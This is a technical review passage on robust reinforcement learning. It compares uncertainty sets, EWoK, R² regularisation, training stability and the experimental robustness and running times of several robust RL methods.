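| Set | Radius that lowers the expected value to 4.90 | Radius that allows all probability on C | Can reach new states |
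| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.31 | 0.90 | Yes |
| KL | 0.335 | 2.30 | No |
| Contamination | 0.387 | 1 | Yes |
| Euclidean | 0.438 | 1.16 | Yes |
| Wasserstein | 0.62 | 1.60 | Yes |
| χ² | 0.874 | 9 | No |

A radius of 1 is therefore moderate for a χ² set and as pessimistic as possible for total variation.

If the ball only has to cover statistical error, its radius can be calculated from the data. For three possible outcomes and n observations of a state-action pair, a standard large-sample approximation gives 95% confidence at a KL radius of about 3/n, so a radius of 0.335 corresponds to only about nine observations. If the ball is meant to cover a difference between simulator and reality, no such formula gives its radius, and the designer has to judge how large the difference could be.

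The KL figure of 2.30 in the table is the worst-path limit, ln(1/p_min), from the November 2026 paper on KL sets by Yudan Wang and colleagues. At that radius, the worst possible next state is certain at every state-action pair, but many pairs reach that point at a smaller radius. If an action's worst outcome has a nominal probability of one half, a radius of 0.69 makes it certain. With a radius of 1 everywhere, the agent treats an action that fails half the time as certain to fail, but still gives some weight to the good outcomes of an action that fails one time in ten.

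The number of samples needed for learning also depends on the radius. Their upper bound has the same order as for ordinary reinforcement learning when the radius is below both (1−γ)² and p_min. With γ = 0.95 and p_min = 0.1, the bound is about 150 times larger at a radius of 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. At the worst-path limit, the number of samples needed no longer depends on the desired accuracy, so if a problem suddenly becomes easy to learn as the radius grows, the radius may be too large.

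Normally distributed noise has no smallest probability, and the shift σ√(2β) grows without limit as the radius increases. A finite number of draws still limits how large a shift EWoK can reach.

### Disturbances that change every transition together

A rectangular uncertainty set lets the disturbance vary independently between states, even though a pole that is 20% heavier in one state is 20% heavier in all of them. EWoK's adversary can therefore push the cart left at one step and right at the next, whichever is worse, and a spread penalty subtracts the worst case in each state separately. Both approaches approximate the same robust Bellman operator, so both can overstate how much a disturbance would reduce the return.

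In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and takes one action, which ends the episode. The dynamics depend on one unknown number p between 0 and 1, which is the same in both states.

- In the first state, the better action earns 1 − p on average.
- In the second state, a safe action earns 0 and a risky action earns 2p − 1 on average.

The worst p is 1 in the first state and 0 for the risky action in the second. If a rectangular adversary chooses p separately in each state, the risky action can lose 1, so the agent should always play safe, and it is guaranteed only 0. But with a shared p, the risky action pays most when the first state pays least. An agent that takes it half the time earns

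½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is. Training against the rectangular set leads the agent to give up this hedge. Its policy of always playing safe still guarantees only 0 when p is shared, so the rectangular set underestimates what is achievable and also selects a worse policy.

The best policy here depends on how likely each starting state is. Always playing safe is best if the agent is certain to start in one particular state, because there is nothing to hedge, but not if both starting states are equally likely. A Bellman equation yields a single policy that is best for every probability distribution over starting states, but no such policy exists in this example.

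A rectangular set can give the exact worst case even when all states share a parameter. If a heavier pole is worse in every state, an adversary that chooses the mass separately in each state still picks the heaviest pole everywhere. This holds only if the set is built from the possible masses, because a KL or norm ball of the same size around every transition distribution also contains changes that no mass could cause.

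*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that an uncertainty set over separate transitions and a single unknown kernel fixed at the outset need not define the same control problem. A pole's mass, for example, stays fixed, so an agent with memory could work it out from the first few movements and adapt. Training against an adversary that can change the dynamics at every step gives the agent no reason to learn to do this.

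### Narrower sets from shared parameters

When the designer knows how the transition probabilities depend on a few physical quantities, data from one part of the environment can reduce uncertainty elsewhere. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known coefficients v₁ and v₂ and unknown channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂.

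The usual method estimates a confidence interval for each transition probability. Schnitzer and colleagues keep only the values of θ that are consistent with all the intervals, then recompute each interval from those values. The table gives each method's bounds on the value of the optimal policy, at 99.9% confidence, after 100,000 simulated episodes.

| Task | Original intervals | Intervals recomputed from shared parameters |
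| --- | --- | --- |
| Mars rover, probability of success | 0 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Betting game, expected reward | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Aircraft, probability of meeting the goal | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.77 |

The recomputed sets are still rectangular, so the adversary can use one value of θ at one position and a different value at the next. The whole improvement therefore comes from making the sets smaller. Requiring a single θ throughout would tighten the lower bounds further or leave them unchanged, but the resulting problem is NP-hard in general and the experiments don't solve it.

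This method can also reveal a wrong model. If no θ fits all the intervals, either the assumed formula is wrong or an event with a probability of at most 0.1% has occurred. But the method requires a formula, and the experiments use models with finitely many states, so it isn't a direct replacement for EWoK or a penalty in a simulator with continuous states.

### Coupled sets that remain solvable

Some uncertainty sets link the states and still permit a Bellman equation. In an r-rectangular set, each transition distribution is a mixture of r basic distributions, where the weights are known and the adversary chooses the basic distributions. Tang and colleagues assume this structure. Kitamura and colleagues present r-rectangularity as a weaker alternative to sa-rectangularity, which can make policies overly conservative.

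The gain is smaller than it seems. Grand-Clément proves that, when rewards don't depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case return as its sa-rectangular extension, in which the adversary can choose different basic distributions at each state-action pair. Because the mixture weights are never negative, the basic distributions with the lowest expected values are the worst choice at every pair, whereas the worst value of p differed between states. An r-rectangular set can still be much less conservative than a ball around each transition distribution, but only because it contains fewer distributions at each pair.

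Another option is to limit how often the adversary can act. In the "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model, the dynamics can depart from the nominal kernel at most k times along a trajectory. The agent's state then includes a counter j of the departures that remain, and the value of an action is

r(s,a) + γ min{ E_P̄[v(·, j)], min over P in U_sa of E_P[v(·, j−1)] }

At each step, the adversary either follows the nominal kernel and keeps its budget j, or departs from the kernel and reduces j by one. When j reaches 0, it can only follow the nominal kernel. In the corridor from the first section, the value of going left falls from 1.01 to 0.37 if each of the 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99. If the adversary can affect only five steps, the value falls to 0.96.

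The budget suits occasional shocks such as a gust of wind, but not a heavier pole, which causes a departure from the nominal kernel at every step. The agent also has to know how many departures have occurred, and Grand-Clément points out that it generally can't tell this from the states it observes.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies fully coupled sets, which link states through shared parameters, and notes that the Bellman-type equation typically fails for them. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes uncertainty through the parameters of the dynamics, which gives narrower and less conservative sets. When a set isn't rectangular, the paper's guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how far the set is from the nearest rectangular one.

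In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) consider worst-case analysis overly pessimistic and instead aim for good average performance over the possible dynamics. They write the kernel as a weighted sum of fixed features, with the same weights for every transition, so that one set of weights can represent a level of friction or wind. On a grid task with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, their method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a version trained only on varied dynamics. The method needs the weights that describe the new environment, and a good average doesn't guarantee a minimum return under any particular kernel.

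## Stability of training

An uncertainty set defines which policy is best, but training can still fail to find that policy. The value updates may not converge, the training data may keep shifting, or the policy may get stuck or oscillate. A method can avoid one of these problems and still have another.

### When value updates converge

Each update replaces v(s) with a reward plus γ times a summary of the next states' values, such as their average. To test for convergence, we can differentiate that summary with respect to each next state's value. If the absolute derivatives never sum to more than 1, the update is a contraction with factor γ, meaning that an error of at most δ in every value becomes an error of at most γδ.

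For the exact robust operator, the derivatives with respect to the next-state values are the worst kernel's probabilities, so they sum to 1 at any radius. The derivatives also sum to 1 for the soft minimum, which comes from penalising the adversary for KL divergence from the nominal kernel P̄. Kim and Sreenath show that these derivatives are the tilted probabilities, proportional to P̄(s') exp(−v(s')/κ), so the update contracts for every temperature κ. A wrong κ only changes the values the updates converge to.

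The R² penalty of Derman and colleagues passes only for small radii. For a single action, the derivatives of E_P̄[v] − α‖v‖ are P̄(s') − αv(s')/‖v‖, and their absolute values can sum to as much as 1 + α√S, where S is the number of states. The update is therefore sure to contract only if

α < (1−γ) / (γ√S)

With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, α must be below about 0.001. If the ball instead limits the sum of the absolute changes, α must be below about 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

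The limit for the Euclidean ball can't be relaxed in general. If each of the 100 states gives a reward of −1 per step, every value is −x, ‖v‖ = 10x, and the update is x ← 1 + 0.99x + 9.9αx. Each state's value is −100 without a penalty, −198 at α = 0.0005, and −10,000 at α = 0.001. Above α = 0.00101, the values fall without bound, because the penalty makes them more negative, which makes the penalty larger. With a reward of +1 per step, the values don't diverge, and α = 0.001 only lowers them from 100 to about 50.

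Derman and colleagues' proof that the greedy policy is optimal also requires monotonicity, meaning that raising a next state's value never lowers the target. They give a second limit on α to ensure this, but say that its interpretation is unclear. The derivative above shows that the limit is the smallest nominal transition probability in the state. If even one transition is impossible, the limit is zero, so the proof covers few realistic environments.

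### EWoK with a fixed temperature

EWoK trains on sampled next states, so with unlimited draws its target uses the average E_p[v], where p is proportional to P̄ exp(−v/κ). Changing a value now has two effects, because it also changes p. Differentiating gives

∂E_p[v]/∂v(s') = p(s') [ 1 − ( v(s') − E_p[v] )/κ ]

These derivatives always sum to 1, but one of them is negative whenever a state's value exceeds the average by more than κ. The table gives them for the three-state example. Its figures were calculated for this report and do not come from Wang and colleagues.

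| κ | A | B | C | Sum of absolute values | Multiplied by γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.295 | 0.348 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.269 | 0.738 | 1.014 | 1.004 |
| 2 | −0.135 | −0.131 | 1.266 | 1.532 | 1.517 |

The update narrowly fails the test at κ = 5 and clearly fails it at κ = 2. At κ = 2, raising A's value from 10 to 11 lowers the target from 1.07 to 0.95 because the adversary then avoids A even more.

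EWoK's convergence theorem avoids this problem because it covers a version of the algorithm that recomputes κ in every round to keep the radius at β. The change in κ cancels the extra term, so the derivatives are the probabilities p again. The published algorithm keeps κ fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover it. EWoK may still converge despite failing the test, but this argument can't show that it does.

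A fixed temperature can also give the update more than one solution. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so its value is 100 at γ = 0.99. A bad state gives no reward, and from it the agent moves to the good state with probability 0.9 at each step. Let κ = 1.

- If the bad state is worth 98.5, the adversary keeps the agent there 33% of the time, and the update returns 98.5.
- If the bad state is worth 0, the difference of 100 makes the adversary keep the agent there practically always, and the update returns 0.

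The same κ corresponds to a KL radius of 0.19 in one solution and 2.30 in the other. When the good state's value is already 100, repeated updates bring the bad state's estimate to 98.5 only if it starts above about 97. A learner that starts with all values at zero and visits the good state much more often could therefore reach the wrong solution.

Using a small number of draws limits how low the bad state's value can fall. With ten draws, all ten lead to the good state 35% of the time, so the bad state is worth at least 97. The soft minimum with κ = 1 has only one solution, 98.8, even with unlimited draws.

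### Training data from a moving kernel

EWoK's kernel depends on the value estimate, so the agent's data change as the estimate changes. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step and ends with probability 0.001 at each step, with γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.2. If we alternate between computing the exact value and recomputing the kernel with unlimited draws, the value goes from 91 to 1, then alternates between 7.2 and 1. When the value of continuing is high, the new kernel makes the episode end almost every time. This lowers the value of continuing, so the next kernel mostly allows the episode to continue.

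Small learning rates prevent this cycle. If the learner moves its estimate only a tenth of the way to each new target, the value settles at about 1.51. The kernel still changes during training, but slowly enough for the estimate to track it.

A replay buffer delays the learner's response to changes in the estimated worst-case kernel. In the walking-robot experiments, Wang and colleagues used a buffer of one million transitions for runs of one million steps, so the learner never discarded any data. For pole balancing with Double DQN, the buffer held 100,000 transitions and the run lasted 50,000 steps. If the learner samples its buffer uniformly, half of its data at the end of training come from kernels that EWoK used in the first half of the run. The PPO learner instead collected 32 steps at a time and then discarded them.

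Old transitions probably make the adversary milder, because the values are usually close together early in training and resampling then barely changes the nominal kernel. In the three-state example, if half of the stored transitions come from the nominal kernel and half from the worst kernel at κ = 5, the average next-state value is 6.45, instead of 4.90 under the worst kernel alone. EWoK stores only the chosen next state. Storing all the candidates would take more memory but let the learner choose again with its current values, although the states it had visited would still depend on the old kernels.

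A regularised learner collects its data from a fixed nominal kernel, though the data still shift as the policy changes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The main weakness is the estimate of the norm or spread, because the same estimate enters every target and its error doesn't average out across states. For example, if the R² penalty should be 0.08 but the norm estimate stays 10% too high, every target is 0.008 too low. With γ = 0.99, the values can end up about 0.8 too low.

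Like a uniform penalty, this error changes the best action only if the radius varies or some actions end the episode sooner. In Derman and colleagues' experiments, R² Double DQN reached about the same training performance as ordinary Double DQN on two control tasks and did better on a third. Wang and colleagues plot returns in the test environments rather than learning curves, so we can't make the same comparison for EWoK.

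### Policies that get stuck

Even with exact values, a policy-gradient method might stop at a bad policy because no small change improves it. In an ordinary MDP this can't happen if every state has some chance of being the starting state. The reason is a property called gradient dominance:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ D × G(π), where D = 1/((1−γ) μ_min)

Here π* is the best policy, μ_min is the smallest starting probability, and G(π) is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any change of policy. If the gradient predicts no improvement, the policy is optimal. But the constant D is 10,000 when γ = 0.99 and there are 100 equally likely starting states, so a nearly flat gradient doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

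Several papers claimed that the same property holds for robust MDPs with almost any uncertainty set. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) gives a two-kernel counterexample in which a policy with a cost of 0 is better than all its neighbours, although another policy has a cost of −1. The two-kernel counterexample by Kitamura and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows the failure more clearly.

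It has two main states and a costly state, and the agent pays 1 whenever it leaves the costly state. Under each kernel, one of the main states is risky and the other is safe, and the two kernels swap these roles. Suppose the agent always takes action 2. With γ = 0.9, the expected future costs of taking each action once and then returning to action 2 are:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
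| Risky | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Safe | 0.81 | 0 |

In the risky state, action 2 leads to the costly state, and action 1 only delays this by one step. In the safe state, action 2 avoids any cost, while action 1 leads to the risky state. If the agent occasionally takes action 1 in one state, the adversary picks the kernel that makes that state safe, and the cost rises. Occasionally taking action 1 in both states also raises the cost, because it saves 0.09 in the risky state but adds 0.81 in the safe one. An agent that always takes action 1 in both states never enters the costly state, but gradient steps don't reach this policy because the cost would have to rise before it fell.

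Other algorithms can't reliably avoid the problem either. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of kernels, even finding a policy within ε of the best is NP-hard for any ε below 0.5γ³/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 3.6, when total costs range from 0 to 10.

One of the refuted claims is the global convergence guarantee for DRPG, the double-loop method described earlier. The proof by Wang and colleagues relies on an inequality that would bound a non-negative gap by a quantity that is never positive. The rate of 1/ε⁴ policy updates holds for sa-rectangular sets but has no valid proof for the s-rectangular sets that DRPG was mainly designed for.

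### Why a unique worst kernel helps

In the counterexample, both kernels are equally bad for the policy that always takes action 2, and they call for opposite changes. If each policy instead has a single worst kernel P, the robust gradient is the ordinary gradient under P. The policy's worst-case return is J(π,P), and the best robust policy's worst-case return is at most J(π*,P). The robust gap is therefore no larger than the gap under P:

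J_U(π*) − J_U(π) ≤ J(π*,P) − J(π,P)

where J_U is the worst-case return. The right side compares two policies in an ordinary MDP, so ordinary gradient dominance bounds it.

A KL penalty makes the worst-case kernel unique. Kitamura and colleagues penalise the adversary for changing the transition probabilities after any action in a state, including actions the policy never takes. If the penalty covered only the actions taken, the adversary could choose any transitions for the others without affecting the objective, so the worst-case kernel wouldn't be unique.

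A set of kernels also satisfies the theorem's condition if one worst kernel gives every action its lowest value at the same time, because at least one policy change is then an improvement under all the worst kernels. Kitamura and colleagues show that sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets have this property. An sa-rectangular KL cap therefore doesn't create these traps, and neither does a norm penalty whose kernels are all valid. These results assume exact gradients and a table of action probabilities, so they don't show that a neural-network policy will avoid bad solutions.

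A unique worst kernel is little help when the uncertainty set is a short list of simulators. Li proves that if every policy has a unique worst kernel in a finite set, that kernel is the same for all policies. As one policy gradually changes into another, the worst kernel can switch only where two kernels tie for worst, and uniqueness rules out such ties. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with that kernel.

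For convex sets that aren't rectangular, Kitamura and colleagues suggest subtracting a constant τ times the squared distance to the nominal kernel from the cost that the adversary maximises. A large enough τ makes the worst kernel unique but also weakens the adversary.

Whether gradient dominance holds for s-rectangular sets is still an open question, but Kitamura and colleagues expect that it does. Li suggests that one could prove it for convex s-rectangular sets by approximating them from the inside with strictly convex sets.

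### Oscillation with trained adversaries

When the adversary is a second learner, its parameters keep changing even if the agent's values are accurate. The original paper, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017), reported that training with an adversary improved stability, but later work is less positive. Zhang et al. (2020), cited in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), found instability and convergence problems even with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, one of the simplest settings in continuous control.

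The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) attributes the instability to training the two learners at the same time. Each changes the other's environment, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce fake data and another learns to detect it.

A two-number game shows how training against an adversary can become unstable. The agent chooses x to increase xy, and the adversary chooses y to decrease it. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx. The solution is x = y = 0, but x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step, so the two spiral away from it. With η = 0.1, their distance from the solution grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

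Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the square of each player's own number changes the factor to (1 − ηλ)² + η². With η = λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.990, so the players spiral inward and converge. The penalty doesn't move the solution in this game, but it usually does in a real robust problem, so a penalty strong enough to stop the oscillation can also change the policy the agent learns.

Another remedy is to let the adversary learn faster than the agent. Double-loop methods nearly solve the adversary's problem before each policy update. For methods that update both together, the most common remedy is to use two different step sizes, according to Wang and colleagues, who proposed DRPG. Neither approach guarantees that a neural-network adversary finds the worst kernel.

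Other researchers change how the adversary trains:

- *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) replaces optimisation with sampling, using noisy gradient steps, and reports consistently better results than earlier methods.
- *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) limits how rationally the adversary can act and adjusts this limit during training.
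- The temperature network of Kim and Sreenath, described earlier, has much less freedom than an adversary that learns its own forces. They found that robust adversarial reinforcement learning gave unstable returns on a simulated walking robot outside the training conditions, while their method's returns declined only modestly.

A steady training reward can also be misleading. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trained agents against one adversary each, then tested them against adversaries from runs with other random seeds. The agents did well against their own adversary but very badly against the others. Agents trained against three adversaries generally maintained their performance in the same test. An agent's training curve can therefore appear to have converged when the agent has only learned to handle one adversary's behaviour.

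## What the experiments show about robustness and cost

In most experiments on robust reinforcement learning, researchers train a policy in one simulator, change a parameter such as a mass, a length or the amount of noise, and measure how far the return falls. Both EWoK and the regularised methods usually beat ordinary learners in these tests. The results are much weaker evidence about which approach is better, because the tasks, learners and noise differ, and because some gains look too large to attribute to the uncertainty sets.

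### EWoK on pole balancing and walking

After their cliff-walking test, Wang and colleagues tried EWoK on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and on standing, walking and running tasks for a simulated two-legged walker. They used Double DQN and PPO for Cartpole, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 for the walker. They trained each agent at one setting, then varied one quantity at a time in the tests.

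| Task | Quantity | Training value | Test range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | Noise on the cart's position (standard deviation) | 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Cartpole | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.15 to 3 |
| Cartpole | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Cartpole | Cart mass | 1 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Cartpole | Gravity | 9.8 | 0.1 to 30 |
| Walker | Average action noise | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Walker | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
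| Walker | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Walker | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 |

The EWoK experiments used 40 random seeds for Double DQN, 20 for PPO, 10 for SAC and 5 for TD3, and each trained policy ran for 30 episodes at each test setting. On Cartpole, EWoK beat the ordinary learner when the noise or the physical parameters moved away from their training values. On the walker tasks, it clearly lost less return than the ordinary learner as the average action noise moved away from zero, and it generally did better when the body or the joints changed.

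Wang and colleagues also compared EWoK with domain randomisation, which varies a parameter of the environment during training. This gives domain randomisation an advantage, because its agent trains on the kind of change used in the test. For Cartpole, they trained a separate randomised agent for each parameter but used a single EWoK agent for all the tests. EWoK still did better away from the training values. One possible reason is that domain randomisation maximises the average return over its training range, which can lower the return at the extremes.

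On the running task, EWoK earned less reward than the ordinary learner in the unchanged environment and more in the altered ones. The temperature κ controls this trade-off. With a large κ, the running agent did well in the training environment and much worse under perturbation. Lowering κ helped in the perturbed walker environments, but Wang and colleagues warn that too low a value can make the policy overly conservative.

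The number of draws N had a less regular effect. A few draws gave only a small gain over the ordinary learner, which fits the limit that N places on the adversary, and more draws didn't always help further. At a fixed κ, a larger N both brings the samples closer to the intended kernel and makes the adversary harsher, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

These results call for some caution because Wang and colleagues report interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This is sensible for comparing typical performance when a few runs are outliers, but someone who wants a robust controller also cares about the worst quarter. The sample is also small for TD3, which had five seeds, so its interquartile mean uses only about three runs.

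The other reason is that some tests go far beyond anything EWoK could have simulated. Raising the standard deviation of the cart noise from 0.01 to 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 47 from the training noise, but 15 draws can't produce a divergence above ln 15, about 2.7. Good results at such high noise are evidence about the policy, but the theory of KL balls doesn't predict them.

None of the experiments includes a regularised method. Wang and colleagues say that existing methods for robust MDPs don't scale well enough for a like-for-like comparison. This explanation is reasonable for the walker tasks but weaker for Cartpole, where Derman and colleagues had already combined R² regularisation with Double DQN in 2023.

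### R² deep Q-learning

Derman and colleagues first tested R² Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. They trained the policies without random movement, then tested them with an increasing probability of moving in a random direction. The R² policy was about as robust as one from robust Q-learning, which solves an optimisation problem at every update, and both were less sensitive to the random moves than ordinary Q-learning. EWoK would have had no effect here, because the training environment was deterministic.

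Derman and colleagues then trained R² Double DQN on three control tasks: Cartpole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Mountain Car (rocking a weak car up a hill). The baselines were ordinary Double DQN and a robust version that again solves an optimisation problem at each step. All three learners used the same five seeds, and the two robust ones used the same radius of 10⁻⁴ for rewards and transitions. After training, they varied two physical parameters in each task.

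R² performed about as well as the optimisation-based baseline, and both were usually more robust than ordinary Double DQN, with two exceptions. All three learners did about equally well when the pole's mass changed in Cartpole, and R² was much more robust than the other two when gravity changed in Mountain Car. R² had also reached a higher return during training on Mountain Car, so some of its advantage there may come from having learned the task better.

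In another test, each episode started with the training parameters, then the dynamics changed abruptly after 20 steps and stayed changed. This is closer to a sudden fault than to a permanently wrong simulator. R² and the optimisation-based baseline both did better than ordinary Double DQN as the change grew.

It is hard to see why the penalty should produce these gains. Once the norm estimate has settled, the penalty subtracts a constant c from the reward at each step, like the uniform penalties discussed earlier. In Cartpole, the reward of 1 per step becomes 1 − c. In Acrobot and Mountain Car, the reward of −1 per step becomes −1 − c, and the final reward of 0 becomes −c. The return in all three tasks depends only on episode length, both before and after the subtraction, so the policies keep the same ranking as long as c is below 1 in Cartpole.

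An exact solver would therefore return the same policy with or without the penalty. The same is true of the optimisation-based baseline if its uncertainty set has the same size and shape at every state-action pair, which may be why the two perform so similarly. The measured robustness must then come from some effect on training, such as the norm estimate changing from batch to batch or smaller values being easier for the network to fit. Training ordinary Double DQN with a small constant subtracted from every reward would be an easy way to check this, and I expect this control to reproduce at least part of the gain.

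### Sampling and penalties in one framework

*Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest of these experiments to a direct comparison. It builds two kinds of robustness into the same learner, a version of PPO, one relying on extra samples and the other on a penalty.

The sampling version draws two next states from the simulator, with values V₁ and V₂, and uses the target

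r + γ [ ½(V₁ + V₂) − δ|V₁ − V₂| ]

With δ = 1/6, as in the experiments, the worse of the two states gets a weight of 2/3 and the better one 1/3. In the three-state example, two independent draws differ in value by 3 on average, so the expected next-state value falls from 8 to 7.5. EWoK with two draws and κ = 5 lowers it to 7.10.

Unlike EWoK, this method changes only the update target. The agent continues from one of the two sampled states, chosen with equal probability, so it visits states as often as it would in the ordinary simulator. The method uses repeated draws, as kernel estimation does, but like regularisation it changes the update.

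The penalty version needs only one next state. It penalises the weights of the value network, and δ sets the penalty's strength. Ganguly and colleagues later adapted this penalty to constrained tasks. They report that their method takes little time to run and performs better than an earlier constrained method.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated robots, with 30 seeds each. They stiffened a leg joint of a hopping robot and a foot joint of a walking robot, and restricted the range of the back actuator of a running robot called HalfCheetah. As these changes grew, returns fell more slowly with either version than with ordinary PPO. In the unchanged environment, the sampling version had slightly lower returns than PPO, while the penalty version had about the same returns and sometimes higher ones.

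These results don't show which version is better, because the training environments differed. The sampling version needs randomness, so Zhou and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.005 and 0.005 to the actions. They trained the penalty version without noise and with a different δ (10⁻⁵), and there is no evidence that the two values of δ represent equally severe disturbances.

The noise is also very small. If the value changes linearly with the noise, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 shift the average noise by only about 0.0006, while actions range from −1 to 1. Preparing for such a small shift seems unlikely to teach a robot to cope with a much stiffer joint. The penalty has a similar problem on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, so a uniform penalty can't change which policy is best. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty may help the network train, which would explain the good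 returns in the unchanged environment.

Both versions were also tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a target. The sampling version was trained with noise between −0.5 and 0.5, and the penalty version with none. Both were then tested with noise between 1 and 1.5, which always pushes in the same direction. The robust policies reached the target, while ordinary PPO's policies failed or were unreliable. This is evidence that the gains can carry over to hardware, although it comes from one task and one kind of disturbance.

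### Offline training with a learned model

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends SAC to learn from a fixed log of transitions while guarding against the kernels in a KL ball. It is a regularisation method because it uses the KL dual described earlier to change the target. The dual needs an average over several next states, but a log usually contains only one for each state and action. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data like its training examples, supplies the others. As in RPQ, a second network predicts the best dual variable for each state-action pair.

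In the DR-SAC experiments, agents trained on five tasks and were compared by their average return over 50 episodes in altered environments. When the length of a pendulum changed by 20%, DR-SAC's return was 35% higher than SAC's. On a lunar landing task with engine power altered by 20%, DR-SAC averaged 240, while every other method averaged below 180. On HalfCheetah, its return stayed above 6,300 as the damping of the back joint varied by up to 50%, while SAC's dropped below 5,950.

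Cui and colleagues highlight a return 9.8 times SAC's on the landing task with engine power reduced by 30%. Such a ratio can be large mainly because SAC's return is small. On HalfCheetah, the gap is only about 6%.

The other robust method in the comparison was robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and coauthors introduced in 2022 for total-variation balls. It matched DR-SAC's robustness in some environments, but both it and its non-robust counterpart performed badly on the pendulum and HalfCheetah tasks even without perturbation. Cui and colleagues suspect that the underlying learner, which stays close to the logged actions, doesn't suit the way they collected their data. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether KL or total-variation sets give more robust policies.

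Robustness may depend on the learned model's errors as well as on the radius. The standard HalfCheetah simulator is deterministic, so a KL adversary can reweight outcomes only because the autoencoder's samples vary. On the pendulum task, at least, changing the size of the autoencoder's internal representation from 5 to 20 made little difference. A diffusion model gave similar robustness but took at least 4.5 times as long to train, and a normalising flow, a third kind of generative model, was unstable.

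### Running times

The table collects the running times. Its last column gives the time for a version that solves the adversary's problem explicitly. The policy-gradient row, taken from Kumar and colleagues, gives times relative to an ordinary gradient.

| Method | Timed quantity | Ordinary version | Robust version | Explicit solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R², 5-by-5 grid | Evaluating one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
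| R², 5-by-5 grid | Finding the best policy | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98 to 119 s |
| R² Q-learning, 10-by-10 grid | One table update | 1.2 µs | 7.7 µs | 30 ms |
| R² Double DQN | One network update | 0.23 to 0.25 ms | 0.81 to 0.83 ms | 7.3 to 7.8 ms |
| Robust policy gradient | One gradient | 1 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 77 to 5,343 |
| DR-SAC | Full training run | 2 to 16 min | 4 to 36 min | Over 50 times DR-SAC |
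| Robust fitted Q-iteration | Full training run | 7 to 17 min | 93 to 238 min | Not measured |
| EWoK with Double DQN | Full training run | 4 min | 5 min | Not measured |
| EWoK with PPO | Full training run | 60 min | 60 min | Not measured |
| EWoK with SAC | Full training run | 5 h | 6 h | Not measured |
| EWoK with TD3 | Full training run | 6 h | 7 h | Not measured |

The table clearly shows that using a penalty formula, when one exists, is much faster than solving the same minimisation with a general-purpose solver. On the small grid, R² evaluates a policy 2,740 times as fast as the solver and gets the same values.

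The largest ratios, 77 to 5,343 for policy gradients, exaggerate the benefit because they come from a comparison with a general linear-programming routine. For the same kind of set, Derman and colleagues cite specialised algorithms whose work per update grows only slightly faster than that of an ordinary update, and comparing with one of these would give a much smaller ratio. Kumar and colleagues also ran the largest linear-programming case only once because it took so long. Their experiments use random models and measure only time, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

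Computing time also depends on the norm. The figures of 1.3 to 1.5 are for sets that limit the sum of absolute changes, where the spread has a simple formula. Other norms need a binary search. With 10 states, the robust gradient for these norms took up to 4.9 times as long to compute as an ordinary gradient. With 500 states it took only 1.7 times as long, because the rest of the computation grows faster than the search.

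Most of DR-SAC's speedup comes from the network that predicts the dual variable. This network needs 5 gradient steps per update, whereas robust fitted Q-iteration needs 1,000 for a similar step and performs much worse with fewer. Solving the dual separately for every state-action pair took over 50 times as long as DR-SAC and didn't make the policies more robust.

### Why the ratios don't give a ranking

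The table does not show whether EWoK uses less compute than R² Double DQN, because EWoK's figure of 1.2 times the ordinary amount is for a whole training run, while R²'s figure of 3.3 times is for a single network update. A run also includes simulating the environment, choosing actions and storing data, and R² does not change the compute these steps need.

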